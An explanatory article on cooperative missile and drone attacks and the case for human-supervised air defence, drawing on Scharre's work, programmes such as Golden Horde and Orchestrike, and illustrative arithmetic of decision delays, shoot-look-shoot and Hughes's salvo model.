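# Cooperative missile attacks and the need for human-supervised defence

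## What is human-supervised defence, and what is a cooperative missile attack?

Warships, air bases and armoured vehicles have weapons for destroying incoming missiles, rockets and drones. Many of these weapons can be used for human-supervised defence, in which the system finds, selects and fires at targets without further orders while an operator watches and can stop it. Some countries have had such defences since the 1980s. A cooperative missile attack is a newer idea, in which the attacking missiles exchange information in flight and adjust to one another, for example to reach a ship from different sides within the same few seconds.

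Some analysts of military technology, most explicitly Paul Scharre, argue that as missiles grow faster and begin to cooperate, defenders will rely more on weapons that fire on their own under human supervision.

### Where the claim comes from

The claim grew out of a survey of automation in weapons already in service, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz is a political scientist. They found that armed forces had used human-supervised weapons only to defend against attacks too fast for a crew to approve every shot "and still defend effectively".

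Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised defences, a figure Scharre was still using in his slides *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (2018). The paper's appendix lists 26 of the 30 as operators of the American Aegis, Patriot or Phalanx or the Dutch Goalkeeper. China, France and Russia have other systems. South Africa's only entry is a vehicle-protection system due in 2015, which is consistent with Scharre and Horowitz's statement that the countries "employ or have in development" at least one system. The count also measures ownership rather than use. Scharre told the podcast 80,000 Hours that militaries have not widely used the automated modes in actual conflicts.

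The 2015 paper does not forecast future missile threats, but Scharre (2016) does in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He argued that the danger of saturation attacks, which involve more simultaneous targets than a defence can engage in the time available, had already led over 30 nations to acquire defences with supervised modes. He expected that advances in autonomy and swarming would probably strengthen this trend, and wrote that future threats "could appear in greater numbers, maneuver more quickly, and coordinate their attacks".

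Scharre qualified this almost at once. He wrote that for many applications a person could still approve each target without losing much time, since approving a target does not mean steering the weapon to it. His original claim was therefore fairly modest. He claimed that approval would take too long in a growing number of situations, but did not say how much that number would grow.

The pressure to automate air defence is much older than discussion of cooperative missile attacks. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in a short history for CNAS (2021) that the kamikaze raids of the Second World War first prompted the US military to automate parts of its air defence. Official language now also considers systems without human supervision. Bloomberg reporters reviewed a US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. According to their article in NDTV, *Pentagon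 Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine includes the statement that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine covers how US forces choose what to attack, so it is weak evidence about missile defence. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

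### What the operator can still do

Two abilities separate the degrees of autonomy: choosing the specific target, and stopping the weapon.

With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and the machine does some or all of the rest. Scharre and Horowitz include ordinary homing missiles in this category. A pilot who fires one at a particular aircraft may be unable to call it back, but the pilot decided what it should hit. Writers call this having a human "in the loop".

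A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets that no person has individually chosen, while an operator "on the loop" can watch it and halt it. US policy counts these weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, and Heller (2023) quotes the Defense Department's term for them, "operator-supervised".

With a fully autonomous weapon the operator can do neither. Scharre and Horowitz's main example is the Israeli Harpy, which circles over a wide area in search of enemy radars and dives into one that fits its criteria. Its seeker need not be more sophisticated than a homing missile's, but it has more time and space to search. The Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, while the American HARM, a missile that also attacks radars, flies for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless somebody launches it at a known radar.

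*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the fact that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". The disagreement matters less for missile defence than for armed drones, because hardly anyone disputes that a ship's gun that fires by itself while a crew watches is a supervised weapon. The harder question is whether the crew can really stop it. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that a supervisor may be unable to follow a machine's decisions in time to override them, and is then in practice out of the loop.

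Scharre treats this as a matter of degree. He defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. If every shot needs approval, a fault can cause at most one wrong engagement before someone can notice. In a supervised system, the harm depends on how fast the system fires and how long the operator takes to recognise a fault. Losing the communications link also matters, because a supervised weapon that keeps firing without one has become fully autonomous. Existing defences mostly avoid that danger because their operators are on the same ship or base, connected by wire, and can physically switch the system off.

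### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the process of dealing with one target. Suppose a missile is heading for a ship whose defence can fire interceptors, which are missiles used to destroy incoming missiles, drones or aircraft. The operator's part in each step of the engagement depends on the mode.

| Step | What happens | Operator approves each shot | Operator supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
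| Detect | A radar or other sensor picks up an object | Watches the display | Watches the display |
| Track | Repeated readings give its course, height and speed | Can compare the track with other information | Same, if time allows |
| Identify | Software checks the track against known types and friend-or-foe signals | Confirms or rejects the result | Can object |
| Choose | Software ranks the threats and proposes or assigns interceptors | Decides whether to engage this target | Set the conditions earlier; can veto |
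| Fire | The launcher fires | Gives the order | Can halt the firing |
| Assess | Sensors show whether the target survived | Decides on a second shot | Can stop further shots |

The two right-hand columns differ most at "choose" and "fire". In supervised mode, the operator decides before the attack by entering engagement rules, which specify when the system may fire based on conditions such as speed, height, direction and identity. Much of the human judgement in a supervised defence therefore happens hours or days before anyone sees a missile.

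The human veto is limited in combat. Scharre and Horowitz concede that controllers may have too little time to prevent the first inappropriate engagement but can stop the system from making another.

The American C-RAM, which protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, shows how little the person approving a shot may need to do. Its radars find and track the incoming round, and its software marks zones around friendly aircraft where the gun may not fire. The operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button. Scharre calls this person a fail-safe and distinguishes that role from two others that people fill in other engagements, making the weapon work and judging whether the use of force is right.

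He illustrates all three with a US air strike over Serbia in April 1999. An aircrew was guiding a weapon toward a suspected radar when, 12 seconds before impact, the picture from its nose sensor sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. So a person can catch a grave error in nine seconds, but that crew had only one weapon to watch and already knew that something was about to happen.

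### Four kinds of attack

A single missile fired at a single ship gives the defenders one track to follow and one engagement to run.

In a planned salvo, the attacker fires many missiles timed to arrive together, and all the coordination happens before the first launch. For example, the attacker might fire eight missiles from two sites, launching the more distant group five minutes earlier. If a headwind slows one missile, it arrives late and alone, because the other seven receive no information about the delay.

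Cooperative missiles are the same eight missiles, connected by a working data link. When one falls behind, the others can take a longer path so that all eight still arrive together. They may have a leader, or a controller elsewhere may direct them.

A swarm has no such controller. Its members coordinate by exchanging information, so if defenders shoot down the drones on one side of a group of fifty, the neighbouring drones spread out to fill the gap. According to Big Think's *Hyperwar*, the members of a true swarm alter their behaviour in response to one another, and most mass drone attacks so far do not meet that standard. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre said that people remotely control most of the drones in Ukraine and that the drones hardly work together. He added that 10,000 drones working cooperatively would be very different from 10,000 each finding its own target.

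A well-planned salvo and a cooperative one can look identical to the crew under attack, because in both, eight tracks converge within seconds. Simultaneous arrival is therefore poor evidence of cooperation, though it is often all an outside observer can see. A defender can also face the time pressure in Scharre's forecast even if the missiles never communicate. The advantage of cooperation is that the missiles can stay coordinated when something goes wrong.

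### Drones and missiles

News reports and official tallies often count drones and missiles together. Attackers send them in the same raids, and defenders track them with many of the same radars and sometimes use the same interceptors against both. The boundary between the two is also blurred. Scharre and Horowitz note that people frequently call the Harpy a drone, although it is essentially a cruise missile that loiters and, unlike a reusable drone, does not come back.

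For human supervision, the important difference between the Harpy and the HARM is speed. At its top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, the Harpy needs almost ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres. At 1,200 kilometres per hour, roughly the speed Scharre and Horowitz give for the HARM, a missile needs 90 seconds, and the fastest missiles take far less. A crew has time to discuss how to respond to a lone slow drone, but against a fast missile it may have time for only one decision, or none.

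Slow drones, however, are cheap enough to send in thousands, and they can exhaust a defence that has plenty of time to shoot at each of them. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025. Slow drones made up about 96% of these more than 5,500 attackers. The case for taking approval away from the crew is weakest against such drones, at least until many arrive at once.

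### What the claim depends on

The first question is whether missiles actually cooperate, because the claim is partly about missiles that may not yet exist in large numbers. Scharre has long forecast them. In a 2014 CNAS report quoted by The Nation, he predicted that robotic forces would "fight as a swarm", with more mass, coordination and speed than the networked forces of the time. If most attacks are still planned salvos, defenders may well need more supervised weapons, but the reason would be the number and speed of incoming weapons, which have been a problem since the kamikazes.

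The claim also assumes that the crew's speed is the limit, and the evidence for this is mixed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, bases its case on the time a ship's crew would spend approving shots by the Phalanx, a gun used as a last-ditch defence against cruise missiles. Scharre compares saturation attacks to fast chess. He says a human partner improves a computer's play in a long game but adds nothing when each move must come within 30 to 60 seconds. Yet C-RAM operators approve every target, and the rounds they defend against also arrive quickly. Removing the approval step will also not save a defence that runs out of interceptors or whose radar detects the missiles too late.

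The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that human-on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions". It blames shortened decision times, machines that act faster than people can think, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Scharre is more hopeful about supervision, but he notes that the pressures that lead a military to automate a weapon could also make it harder for a person to act as its fail-safe. A faster attack strengthens the argument for letting the system fire on its own, but it also leaves the supervisor less time to notice that the system has chosen the wrong target.

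## How do missiles cooperate, and which can do so today?

A cooperative missile can send the rest of its group its position, expected arrival time, what its seeker (the sensor in its nose) has found, and which target it is attacking. Missiles can use this information to hit at the same time, approach from chosen angles or surround a target, according to *Cooperative missile guidance design using Distributed Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion* (2025). By late 2026, small groups of drones had cooperated in some of these ways in combat in Ukraine, and American glide bombs had done so on a test range. Public evidence that fast missiles have cooperated in war is missing or disputed.

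### What the group gains and what the crew sees

The simplest benefit of cooperation is that missiles can arrive together even when one is running late. Defenders see tracks that started out well spaced bunch up in the last minutes. This makes it harder to choose targets and fire, because all the decisions fall within the same few seconds. The next missile may also arrive before anyone can tell whether the first interceptor hit.

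Missiles that share their positions can also spread out and attack from several directions. A salvo can do this on routes fixed before launch, but a cooperative group can restore its spacing when one missile drifts. The defending crew sees tracks on several bearings and may not recognise them as a single attack at first. Detection and tracking suffer most, because the sensors have to watch every side at once.

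A group can also divide the targets. Missiles that don't communicate may all home in on the largest ship in a formation. If each missile transmits its target to the others, the group can attack more ships or send an agreed number at each. Defenders cannot tell from the early part of a track which ship a missile will attack, so the "choose" step gets harder, and two ships may fire at the same missile while none fires at another.

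Missiles can sometimes divide targets without exchanging messages. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Straits Times reprint from The Economist, describes a Brimstone salvo in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. Planners can set such a rule before launch, which puts Brimstone near the border between a planned salvo and cooperation.

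To replace lost members, the missiles need a way to communicate. When one drops out, another takes over its target, so a crew that has just shot down the missile heading for the carrier may see a different one turn toward the carrier. This makes assessing harder, because shooting down a missile no longer means its target is safe. The defence must also repeat the "choose" step, because a missile it had ranked as a minor threat may now be urgent.

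Finally, one missile can search with its radar and pass on what it finds, while the others keep their radars off and fly low until the end. Defenders can detect a radar seeker's emissions, but the crew may pick up only one radar and reasonably conclude that it faces one missile. This makes both detection and identification harder.

Some of these forms of cooperation support the case for supervised weapons more strongly than others. When missiles divide targets among themselves and replace losses, they add work for an operator who approves each shot, at the step where that operator is already busiest. Silent approaches and attacks from several sides shorten the warning, and even a system that fires on its own cannot shoot at a missile its sensors have not found.

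### Drones in Ukraine

The best evidence of cooperation in combat comes from small, slow drones. Alex Fink, head of the Ukrainian-founded company Swarmer, says its swarm technology has been in combat since April 2024, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). The first success The Straits Times mentions came only in September 2025, when a single operator used a scout drone to find a target and two bombers attacked it automatically. Swarmer says it has since tested groups of up to 25.

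Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site, says Swarmer's system shows "elements of real swarm behavior". An operator sets the mission and the area, and the drones divide scouting and attack roles, react to losses and adjust their routes without a separate order for each step. Militarnyi adds that the deployments are still small and tactical. Another Ukrainian system, Sine Engineering's Pasika, does less, as its drones fly to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator gives them targets.

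In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who directs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said that swarms were "currently in the test phase", and that there was a lot the ministry could not reveal. The ministry has been more open about group control for deliveries. In November, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) reported that front-line units were using software that plans routes for a group of cargo drones and keeps them from colliding. The operator flies each drone by hand for the final minutes. This is still far from a group that can reassign targets under fire.

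Russia has far more drones, but as far as outsiders can tell, they cooperate less. Militarnyi judges that individual Shahed-type drones generally follow assigned routes, and that no public evidence shows hundreds of them reassigning missions after losses. Russian state media disagree. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* (July 2026) relays an article from the Russian defence ministry's magazine, which describes groups of 20 to 30 Geran drones, the Russian-made Shaheds, dividing the roles of scout, decoy and attacker. The magazine claims that in February 2026 such a group overloaded Ukrainian air defences "by 300-400%". TASS does not explain how the figure was measured. Drones flying fixed routes with plenty of decoys would also overload a defence, so the figure is poor evidence of cooperation even if it is right.

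Russian drones exchange data mainly so that people can steer them from farther away. Their radios form a mesh network, in which each radio can pass on signals for the others. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reports an account by an adviser to Ukraine's president of a strike on a business centre in Kyiv in September 2026. One jet-powered drone hit the building while a second circled nearly three kilometres above, relaying the control signal and filming. Militarnyi's *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks* (2026) puts the reach of these relay chains at 150 to 175 kilometres from the last ground station, about twice the 2025 figure. A person still chooses the target and steers the drone. The drones relay signals for one another but do not adjust to one another, so they do not meet the definition of cooperative missiles, although cooperative missiles would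 need such radios.

The Russian V2U attack drone comes closer to cooperating. According to The Straits Times, the colour of each drone's wings marks its place in the group's queue. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target.

A large number of drones is weak evidence that they cooperated. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes in March 2026 with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms "may have played a role", but good planning may have too. Israel's use of a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, which the newspaper calls the first in combat, is also hard to assess because it is unclear how the drones communicated.

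### Golden Horde and the weapons tested in public

The clearest public demonstration of cooperation between air-launched munitions is the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme. Its engineers added radios and cooperative software to the Small Diameter Bomb, a glide bomb that fighters carry. In the first test, at the end of 2020, an F-16 dropped two of the modified bombs. A software loading error made the test only a partial success, as Scott reported in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*.

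The second test, on 19 February 2021, is the one people usually have in mind. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) flew four bombs. According to its release, which MilitaryLeak (2021) reposted, the bombs connected with each other, identified a target that appeared during the flight, and followed rules of engagement that the testers had set beforehand. They then assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. The weapons carried out the "choose" step themselves, within limits that people had entered earlier. Supervised defences divide the work between people and machine in much the same way.

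In the final test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s dropped six bombs (AFRL, 2021). While the bombs were in flight, a ground station sent them a new high-priority target. Two bombs hit a single location at the same time, while two others made a synchronised attack on separate targets. The tests took place on an American range, and AFRL's releases do not describe any attempt to jam the radios or shoot at the bombs, so the tests showed that the cooperation works when nobody interferes with it.

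The Air Force did not turn the bombs into an operational weapon. Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions* reported in June 2021 that Golden Horde would not immediately become a programme of record, meaning one with its own settled place in the Pentagon budget. The Air Force also scrapped a cooperative version of an air-launched decoy, which it had planned to fly alongside the bombs in a more complex trial in 2022. AFRL moved the work into a simulation environment called Colosseum, where engineers pair real weapons with virtual copies, according to Breaking Defense. In November 2022 an Air Force official said in a broadcast that Golden Horde was closing, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Its lessons were to be used in Colosseum and in a programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters.

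American tests have since moved toward small drones. A company-supplied account in Defense and Munitions describes a live test in Florida in which one operator used software from Auterion, an American firm, to command three attack drones that destroyed three separate targets. Auterion's head told The Economist that when one drone in a group is lost, another automatically takes over its target. The Florida account does not describe the group losing a drone, so the company's word is the only support for that claim.

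### What makers and governments claim

The oldest claim concerns the Soviet P-700 Granit, a large supersonic anti-ship missile that entered service in 1983. In the usual account, given by the military news site TWZ, one missile in a group climbs, searches for ships, sorts what it finds and assigns targets to the missiles flying below. If the defenders shoot it down, another climbs to take its place. Near the end, each surviving missile finds its own target. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American pressure group, repeats the claim about the climbing missile and its replacement as fact, and says a group has four to eight missiles.

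CMANO-DB, a database for players of a naval wargame, gives a different account, in which the climbing missile sends its findings back to the "command platform", presumably the ship or submarine that fired the salvo, for further target designation. If that is right, the missile served as a forward sensor and people may still have chosen the targets, whereas in TWZ's account the group operated on its own. The database is weak evidence, since it lists Wikipedia among its sources, but the opposing accounts are not first-hand either. There is no publicly known case of a Granit group attacking ships in combat, so neither version has been checked against a real attack.

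The usual account of the Granit is disputed, but if it is accurate, Western navies have had to plan against cooperative missiles for over forty years, and these missiles are not purely a future threat. It is unclear how much of the Granit's behaviour Russia carried over into its newer anti-ship missiles.

Europe's main programme is Orchestrike, from the missile maker MBDA. Aviation Week reported in 2024 that Orchestrike would let missiles reassign targets when the group loses a member, fly around air defences and synchronise their arrival, which covers much of the list at the start of this section. In a release carried by ASDNews, *Orchestrike* (2024), MBDA promises that the missiles will only ever work "within the boundaries of operator input". SPEAR 3, a small cruise missile for Britain's F-35B fighters, will be the first weapon to use it. In July 2026 MBDA told Janes that it hoped to have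 the missile certified for integration on the British jets by the end of the year so that full testing could begin. *SPEAR 3 flies on F-35B for first time* (Jennings, 2026) reports that Britain expects to field the missile on the jet in the early 2030s. Those dates are for the missile, and the cooperative software could come later.

American production will start sooner. Forecast International's *Barracuda-500M Affordable Cruise Missiles at Scale* (2026) reports that the defence company Anduril plans to deliver at least 3,000 cruise missiles to the US Army within three years, with deliveries expected in early 2027. Operators designate the targets. Anduril's Lattice software can coordinate groups of uncrewed systems and could let the missiles cooperate, but the company describes its cooperative functions as optional, according to Defence Industry Europe. The Aviationist (2026) describes a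 September 2024 test in which a single missile navigated by itself for over 30 minutes and homed in on a set of coordinates.

Shield AI (2026), an American software company, announced that it had tested its teaming software in Spain on the Hornet, an interceptor drone from the European manufacturer Destinus. The companies intended the trial to prepare for using the software on the Ruta, a cheap jet-powered strike weapon. They plan to carry out the next phase, coordinated attacks by several Rutas, in Ukraine. In Russia, the state corporation Rostec says it has tested a system in which the first drone to find a target passes it to the others, which then strike simultaneously. Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026) adds that one operator can control up to ten drones. Sputnik is a state outlet repeating the developer's claims, and the drones are light aircraft much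 slower than missiles.

China's capability is the hardest to assess. Its engineers have published on cooperative guidance for years, including a 2020 paper from a Xi'an university on how several missiles can encircle a target, but this research does not show that any Chinese missile in service uses such guidance. A lack of announced tests would not rule it out, because China is not obliged to publicise tests on its own ranges. A defender planning for a war in the Pacific would be unwise to assume that Chinese missiles cannot cooperate, but this caution is not evidence that they can.

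### Research on paper

Academic work is well ahead of any weapon that armed forces have shown in public. *Nonlinear Guidance for Arrival Time and Arrival Angle Control Using Trajectory Shaping* (2026) deals with steering a missile so that it arrives at a set time and from a set angle. *Many-vs-Many Missile Guidance via Virtual Targets* (2025) deals with guiding several missiles against several targets. Some of this research would help defenders. The 2025 paper cites a 2012 doctoral thesis on cooperative guidance for area air defence, in which the cooperating missiles would be the interceptors.

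Researchers also criticise one another's designs for weaknesses that would matter in combat. *Cooperative missile guidance design* objects to an earlier scheme in which the other missiles follow one leader, because losing the leader, or contact with it, would endanger the whole attack. The Granit is usually said to deal with this problem by having another missile climb to replace the leader. More recent designs spread the decisions across the group so that no single missile is essential.

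Engineers mostly demonstrate these methods in computer simulation. A simulated missile receives every message on time unless the programmer decides otherwise, and running a thousand more attacks costs almost nothing. Real weapons have faulty software, radios that drop out and crews shooting at them. The Air Force's Golden Horde program went from two bombs to six in about half a year, then returned to simulation. Going from six bombs on a friendly range to a large group of fast missiles attacking a defended ship would take a great deal of testing that no government has described in public.

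### What limits cooperation

Cooperation usually depends on a data link, which defenders can jam. Jamming can stop the missiles from coordinating, but each one still has its warhead and possibly its last assigned target. The attack would then resemble a planned salvo, which may be dangerous enough. Defenders can also detect the missiles' transmissions, which partly undoes the benefit of approaching with their radars off. Armed forces keep secret how well their links resist jamming and detection.

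Distance, delay and group size also limit these links. Militarnyi reports that video quality and delay are the main limits on Russia's relay chains, but that the delay does little harm because most targets are stationary, such as railway and fuel sites. Delay would matter more against a moving ship, or between fast missiles meant to arrive within a few seconds of one another. Michael Bohnert of the research organisation RAND told Moroziuk that mesh networking is "a 15-year-old consumer technology" and that the hard part is making it work over long distances while everything moves. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, largely because these networks are hard to scale up.

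An attacker with enough weapons or a good enough plan may not think cooperation is worth its price, since money spent on radios and software could buy more missiles. AFRL once planned a cruise missile called Gray Wolf that would cost $100,000 and attack in swarms, but Defense Daily later described a scaled-down prototype effort. Russia builds thousands of Shahed-type drones a month and mixes them with decoys, which overloads defences with little or no cooperation between the drones. Ukraine's Spiderweb operation of June 2025 used 117 drones to attack bomber bases deep inside Russia. According to Militarnyi, it depended on eighteen months of preparation, and the drones did not act as a swarm.

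Testing adds to the cost because a realistic trial needs several weapons in the air at once. General Arnold Bunch, who led the command responsible for Golden Horde, said that live testing "becomes costly" and could need a lot of labour. The number of situations to check also grows quickly with the number of missiles. A group of eight has 256 possible sets of survivors, counting all and none, before testers vary the order or timing of the losses. Simulation can cover many more of these cases, but its results are only as good as its model of the radios and the defenders.

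The attacker also risks a shared failure, because missiles with the same software can all fail in the same way, and a link can spread one missile's mistake to the rest. For example, if a V2U drone loses sight of the drone in front, it may go ahead out of turn and take its followers with it. Scharre's idea of damage potential, the harm a faulty system can do before a person corrects it, also applies. If the searching missile mistakes a ferry for a warship, the whole group may attack the ferry, whereas unconnected missiles would each have to make the mistake.

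This is one reason for people to keep control of target selection. Fink said he does not want Swarmer's systems to decide whether a target is relevant, and MBDA promises to keep its missiles within the operator's limits. Tight limits reduce the risk of a shared mistake, but also make the group less able to adapt after launch.

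## How does an attack that arrives together use up time and interceptors?

A ship's crew gets no more warning of twelve missiles arriving together than of one. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how such an attack uses up time and interceptors. The examples below use round, illustrative numbers and do not describe any actual ship, missile or interceptor.

### How many shots fit into the warning

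A missile that flies low over the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is fairly close, because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines. A ship's radar can first detect it at a distance of about 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. The 4.12 includes a small allowance for the atmosphere bending radar waves. If the radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile is 5 metres above it, the distance is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres.

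A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly slower than sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in 31 seconds. In practice, the defender would have slightly less time to respond, because a radar needs several readings before it has a usable track.

Suppose the ship's interceptors also fly at 900 metres per second and cannot hit anything closer than 2 kilometres. The crew fires one interceptor, watches whether it hits, and fires again only if the missile survives. Each shot comes after a decision delay, the time between having a usable track and firing.

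With a delay of 10 seconds, the slower missile covers 3 kilometres before the first interceptor leaves. The two then approach each other at 1,200 metres per second and meet 18.5 kilometres from the ship, about half a minute after the missile came over the horizon. If the interceptor misses, the crew takes another 10 seconds to launch the next one, which meets the missile at 11.6 kilometres. If that misses too, a third would meet it at 6.5 kilometres and a fourth at 2.6, just outside the minimum range. With a delay of 30 seconds, the crew gets only two shots, at 14 kilometres and 3.7.

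With a 10-second delay, the crew has time for one useful shot at the faster missile, and the interceptor meets it 9.3 kilometres from the ship. A second interceptor would meet it at 160 metres, which is far too late. With a 30-second delay, the missile is about 640 metres away when the crew is ready to fire, too close for a useful shot.

| Decision delay before every shot | Shots at a missile flying at 300 m/s | Shots at a missile flying at 900 m/s |
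|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 |
| 5 seconds | 5 | 2 |
| 10 seconds | 4 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 2 | 0 |

Saving time helps only when it makes room for another shot. Against the faster missile, cutting the delay from 10 seconds to 8 gains nothing, but cutting it to 7 allows a second shot. A third shot requires a total delay of less than two seconds, including the sensors' check on whether the last interceptor hit. That is too fast for a person to take part in the decision, and many machines might not manage it either. The top row of the table is therefore a limit set by speed and distance, which automation cannot improve on.

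### One approval each, or one for the group

The table assumes that the crew can give its whole attention to one missile. If twelve arrive together and an operator has to approve each target separately, taking 6 seconds for each, the approvals take 72 seconds.

Against the slower missiles this just about works. The operator approves the last target when it is 6 kilometres away, and an interceptor can still reach it. Approvals remain useful until about 83 seconds after the missiles appear, so one operator working at this pace could handle at most thirteen such targets. But the operator spends more than a minute approving first shots, and the earliest of these hit or miss while others are still waiting for approval. To order a second shot at a missile that survived, the operator has to leave a target that nobody has fired at yet.

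Approving each target separately fails against the faster missiles. An interceptor must launch within 26 seconds to meet its target outside the minimum range, and the operator can approve only four targets in that time. The ship never fires at the other eight, however many interceptors it carries.

If the operator can approve the whole group with one decision, also taking 6 seconds, all twelve interceptors launch together and meet the fast missiles 11 kilometres out. That leaves time for another 6-second decision and a second shot at any survivors, just under 3 kilometres out.

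Simultaneous arrival makes the difference. If the same twelve fast missiles came 30 seconds apart, the operator could approve every shot individually and still fire twice at each missile, because each engagement would end before the next began. The arithmetic is the same for a planned salvo and a cooperative one.

Group approval keeps a person in the decision, but someone who has 6 seconds for twelve tracks can only judge whether the ship is under attack, and can hardly check whether one of the twelve is an airliner. The crew gives up the individual check it would have if it approved each shot, but the ship can defend itself. Group approval also loses very little time compared with letting the system fire on its own. A machine that needed 3 seconds before each shot would get two shots at each fast missile, as many as the crew gets with one 6-second approval for the group.

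### Firing twice, or firing and looking

The number of interceptors a defence uses also depends on how much time it has. A crew with enough time can fire once at a target, check the result, and fire again only if the target survived, a tactic called shoot-look-shoot. Without that time, it has to fire two interceptors at once to have the same chance of destroying the target, and it often wastes one.

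Glazebrook and Washburn (2004) give an example in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, a review of the mathematics. If each shot has a 90% chance of killing the target, two shots kill it 99% of the time. Firing both at once uses two shots. Firing the second only if the first is seen to fail gives the same 99% but uses 1.1 shots on average, because the second is needed only one time in ten.

With a lower chance of success, the saving is smaller but still large. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying its target and twelve missiles are coming. If the ship fires two interceptors at each missile, it uses 24. Each missile has a 9% chance of surviving both, so the expected number of leakers (missiles that get through) is 12 × 0.09, or 1.08. With shoot-look-shoot, the ship first fires one interceptor at each missile and expects 3.6 missiles to survive. It then fires one more at each survivor, so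 it uses 15.6 interceptors on average, with the same expected number of leakers.

| Firing plan against 12 missiles, 70% chance per shot | Rounds of firing | Interceptors used on average | Expected leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at each | 1 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Two at each, together | 1 | 24 | 1.08 |
| One, look, one more at survivors | 2 | 15.6 | 1.08 |
| Three at each, together | 1 | 36 | 0.32 |
| One, look, two more at survivors | 2 | 19.2 | 0.32 |
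| One, look, one, look, one | 3 | 16.7 | 0.32 |

The expected 1.08 leakers is an average over many attacks. The ship would stop all twelve missiles in about one attack in three.

A crew that takes longer to decide needs more interceptors. Against the fast missile, a crew with a 10-second delay can fire only one round, so it needs 24 interceptors to keep the expected leakers to 1.08. A crew with a 7-second delay can fire two rounds and needs 15.6. Deciding three seconds sooner therefore saves about eight interceptors per attack. If the ship carries 100 interceptors, the slower crew can fight four such attacks and the faster crew six.

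On the same figures, a ship that needs separate approval for each target fires at only four of the twelve fast missiles, and about nine get through. One approval for the whole group reduces the expected number getting through to 1.08. Removing the approval delay would reduce it to 0.32, but that depends on a machine fast enough for a third round. So on these numbers, nearly all the benefit comes from replacing separate approvals with a single one, and removing approval entirely adds much less. The comparison assumes that an operator can judge a group of twelve in 6 seconds, which cannot be established by calculation.

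A better interceptor can partly substitute for this speed. If the chance of a kill rises from 70% to 90%, firing one interceptor at each missile leaves 1.2 expected leakers. That is nearly as good as firing 24 of the weaker ones, and the crew does not need a second look.

The look can go wrong. A damaged missile may keep flying for a while, or debris may resemble a survivor on radar, so the crew may fire at something it has already destroyed. Glazebrook and Washburn prove that when looks are unreliable, and all the targets and shots are alike, a defender who fires one shot at a time should always fire at the target most likely to have survived. Software can keep twelve such probabilities up to date more easily than a tired crew can. It can therefore help choose targets even if it isn't allowed to fire without approval.

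### Hughes's salvo model

The examples so far have involved one ship. With several ships, it also matters how the missiles divide among them. Analysts usually study this with a model by Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who later taught at the Naval Postgraduate School. He introduced it in a 1986 book on fleet tactics and gave the full derivation in a 1992 report, *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*. A journal version, *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, followed in 1995. Wills (2022), writing for the Center for Maritime Strategy, calls the equations a standard method for understanding combat with cruise missiles.

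Earlier equations for gun battles described two fleets wearing each other down with continuous fire. Hughes treated a missile attack as a single pulse. The missiles arrive, the defenders stop as many as they can, and the rest hit. As a formula:

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) / b₁

A is the number of attacking ships, and each fires α well-aimed missiles. B is the number of defending ships, and each can stop b₃ missiles. It takes b₁ hits to put one defending ship out of action, and ΔB is the number of defending ships the attack puts out of action. Hughes counted a ship as out of action when it could no longer fight, even if it was still afloat. He estimated that sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance as disabling it.

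The subtraction is the important part, and Hughes arrived at it by studying past battles. He could match the aircraft carrier battles of 1942 by assuming that each carrier's aircraft would put one enemy carrier out of action, without a separate term for the defence. For the Battle of the Marianas in June 1944, he had to subtract the aircraft that the defenders shot down, because American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become too effective to leave out.

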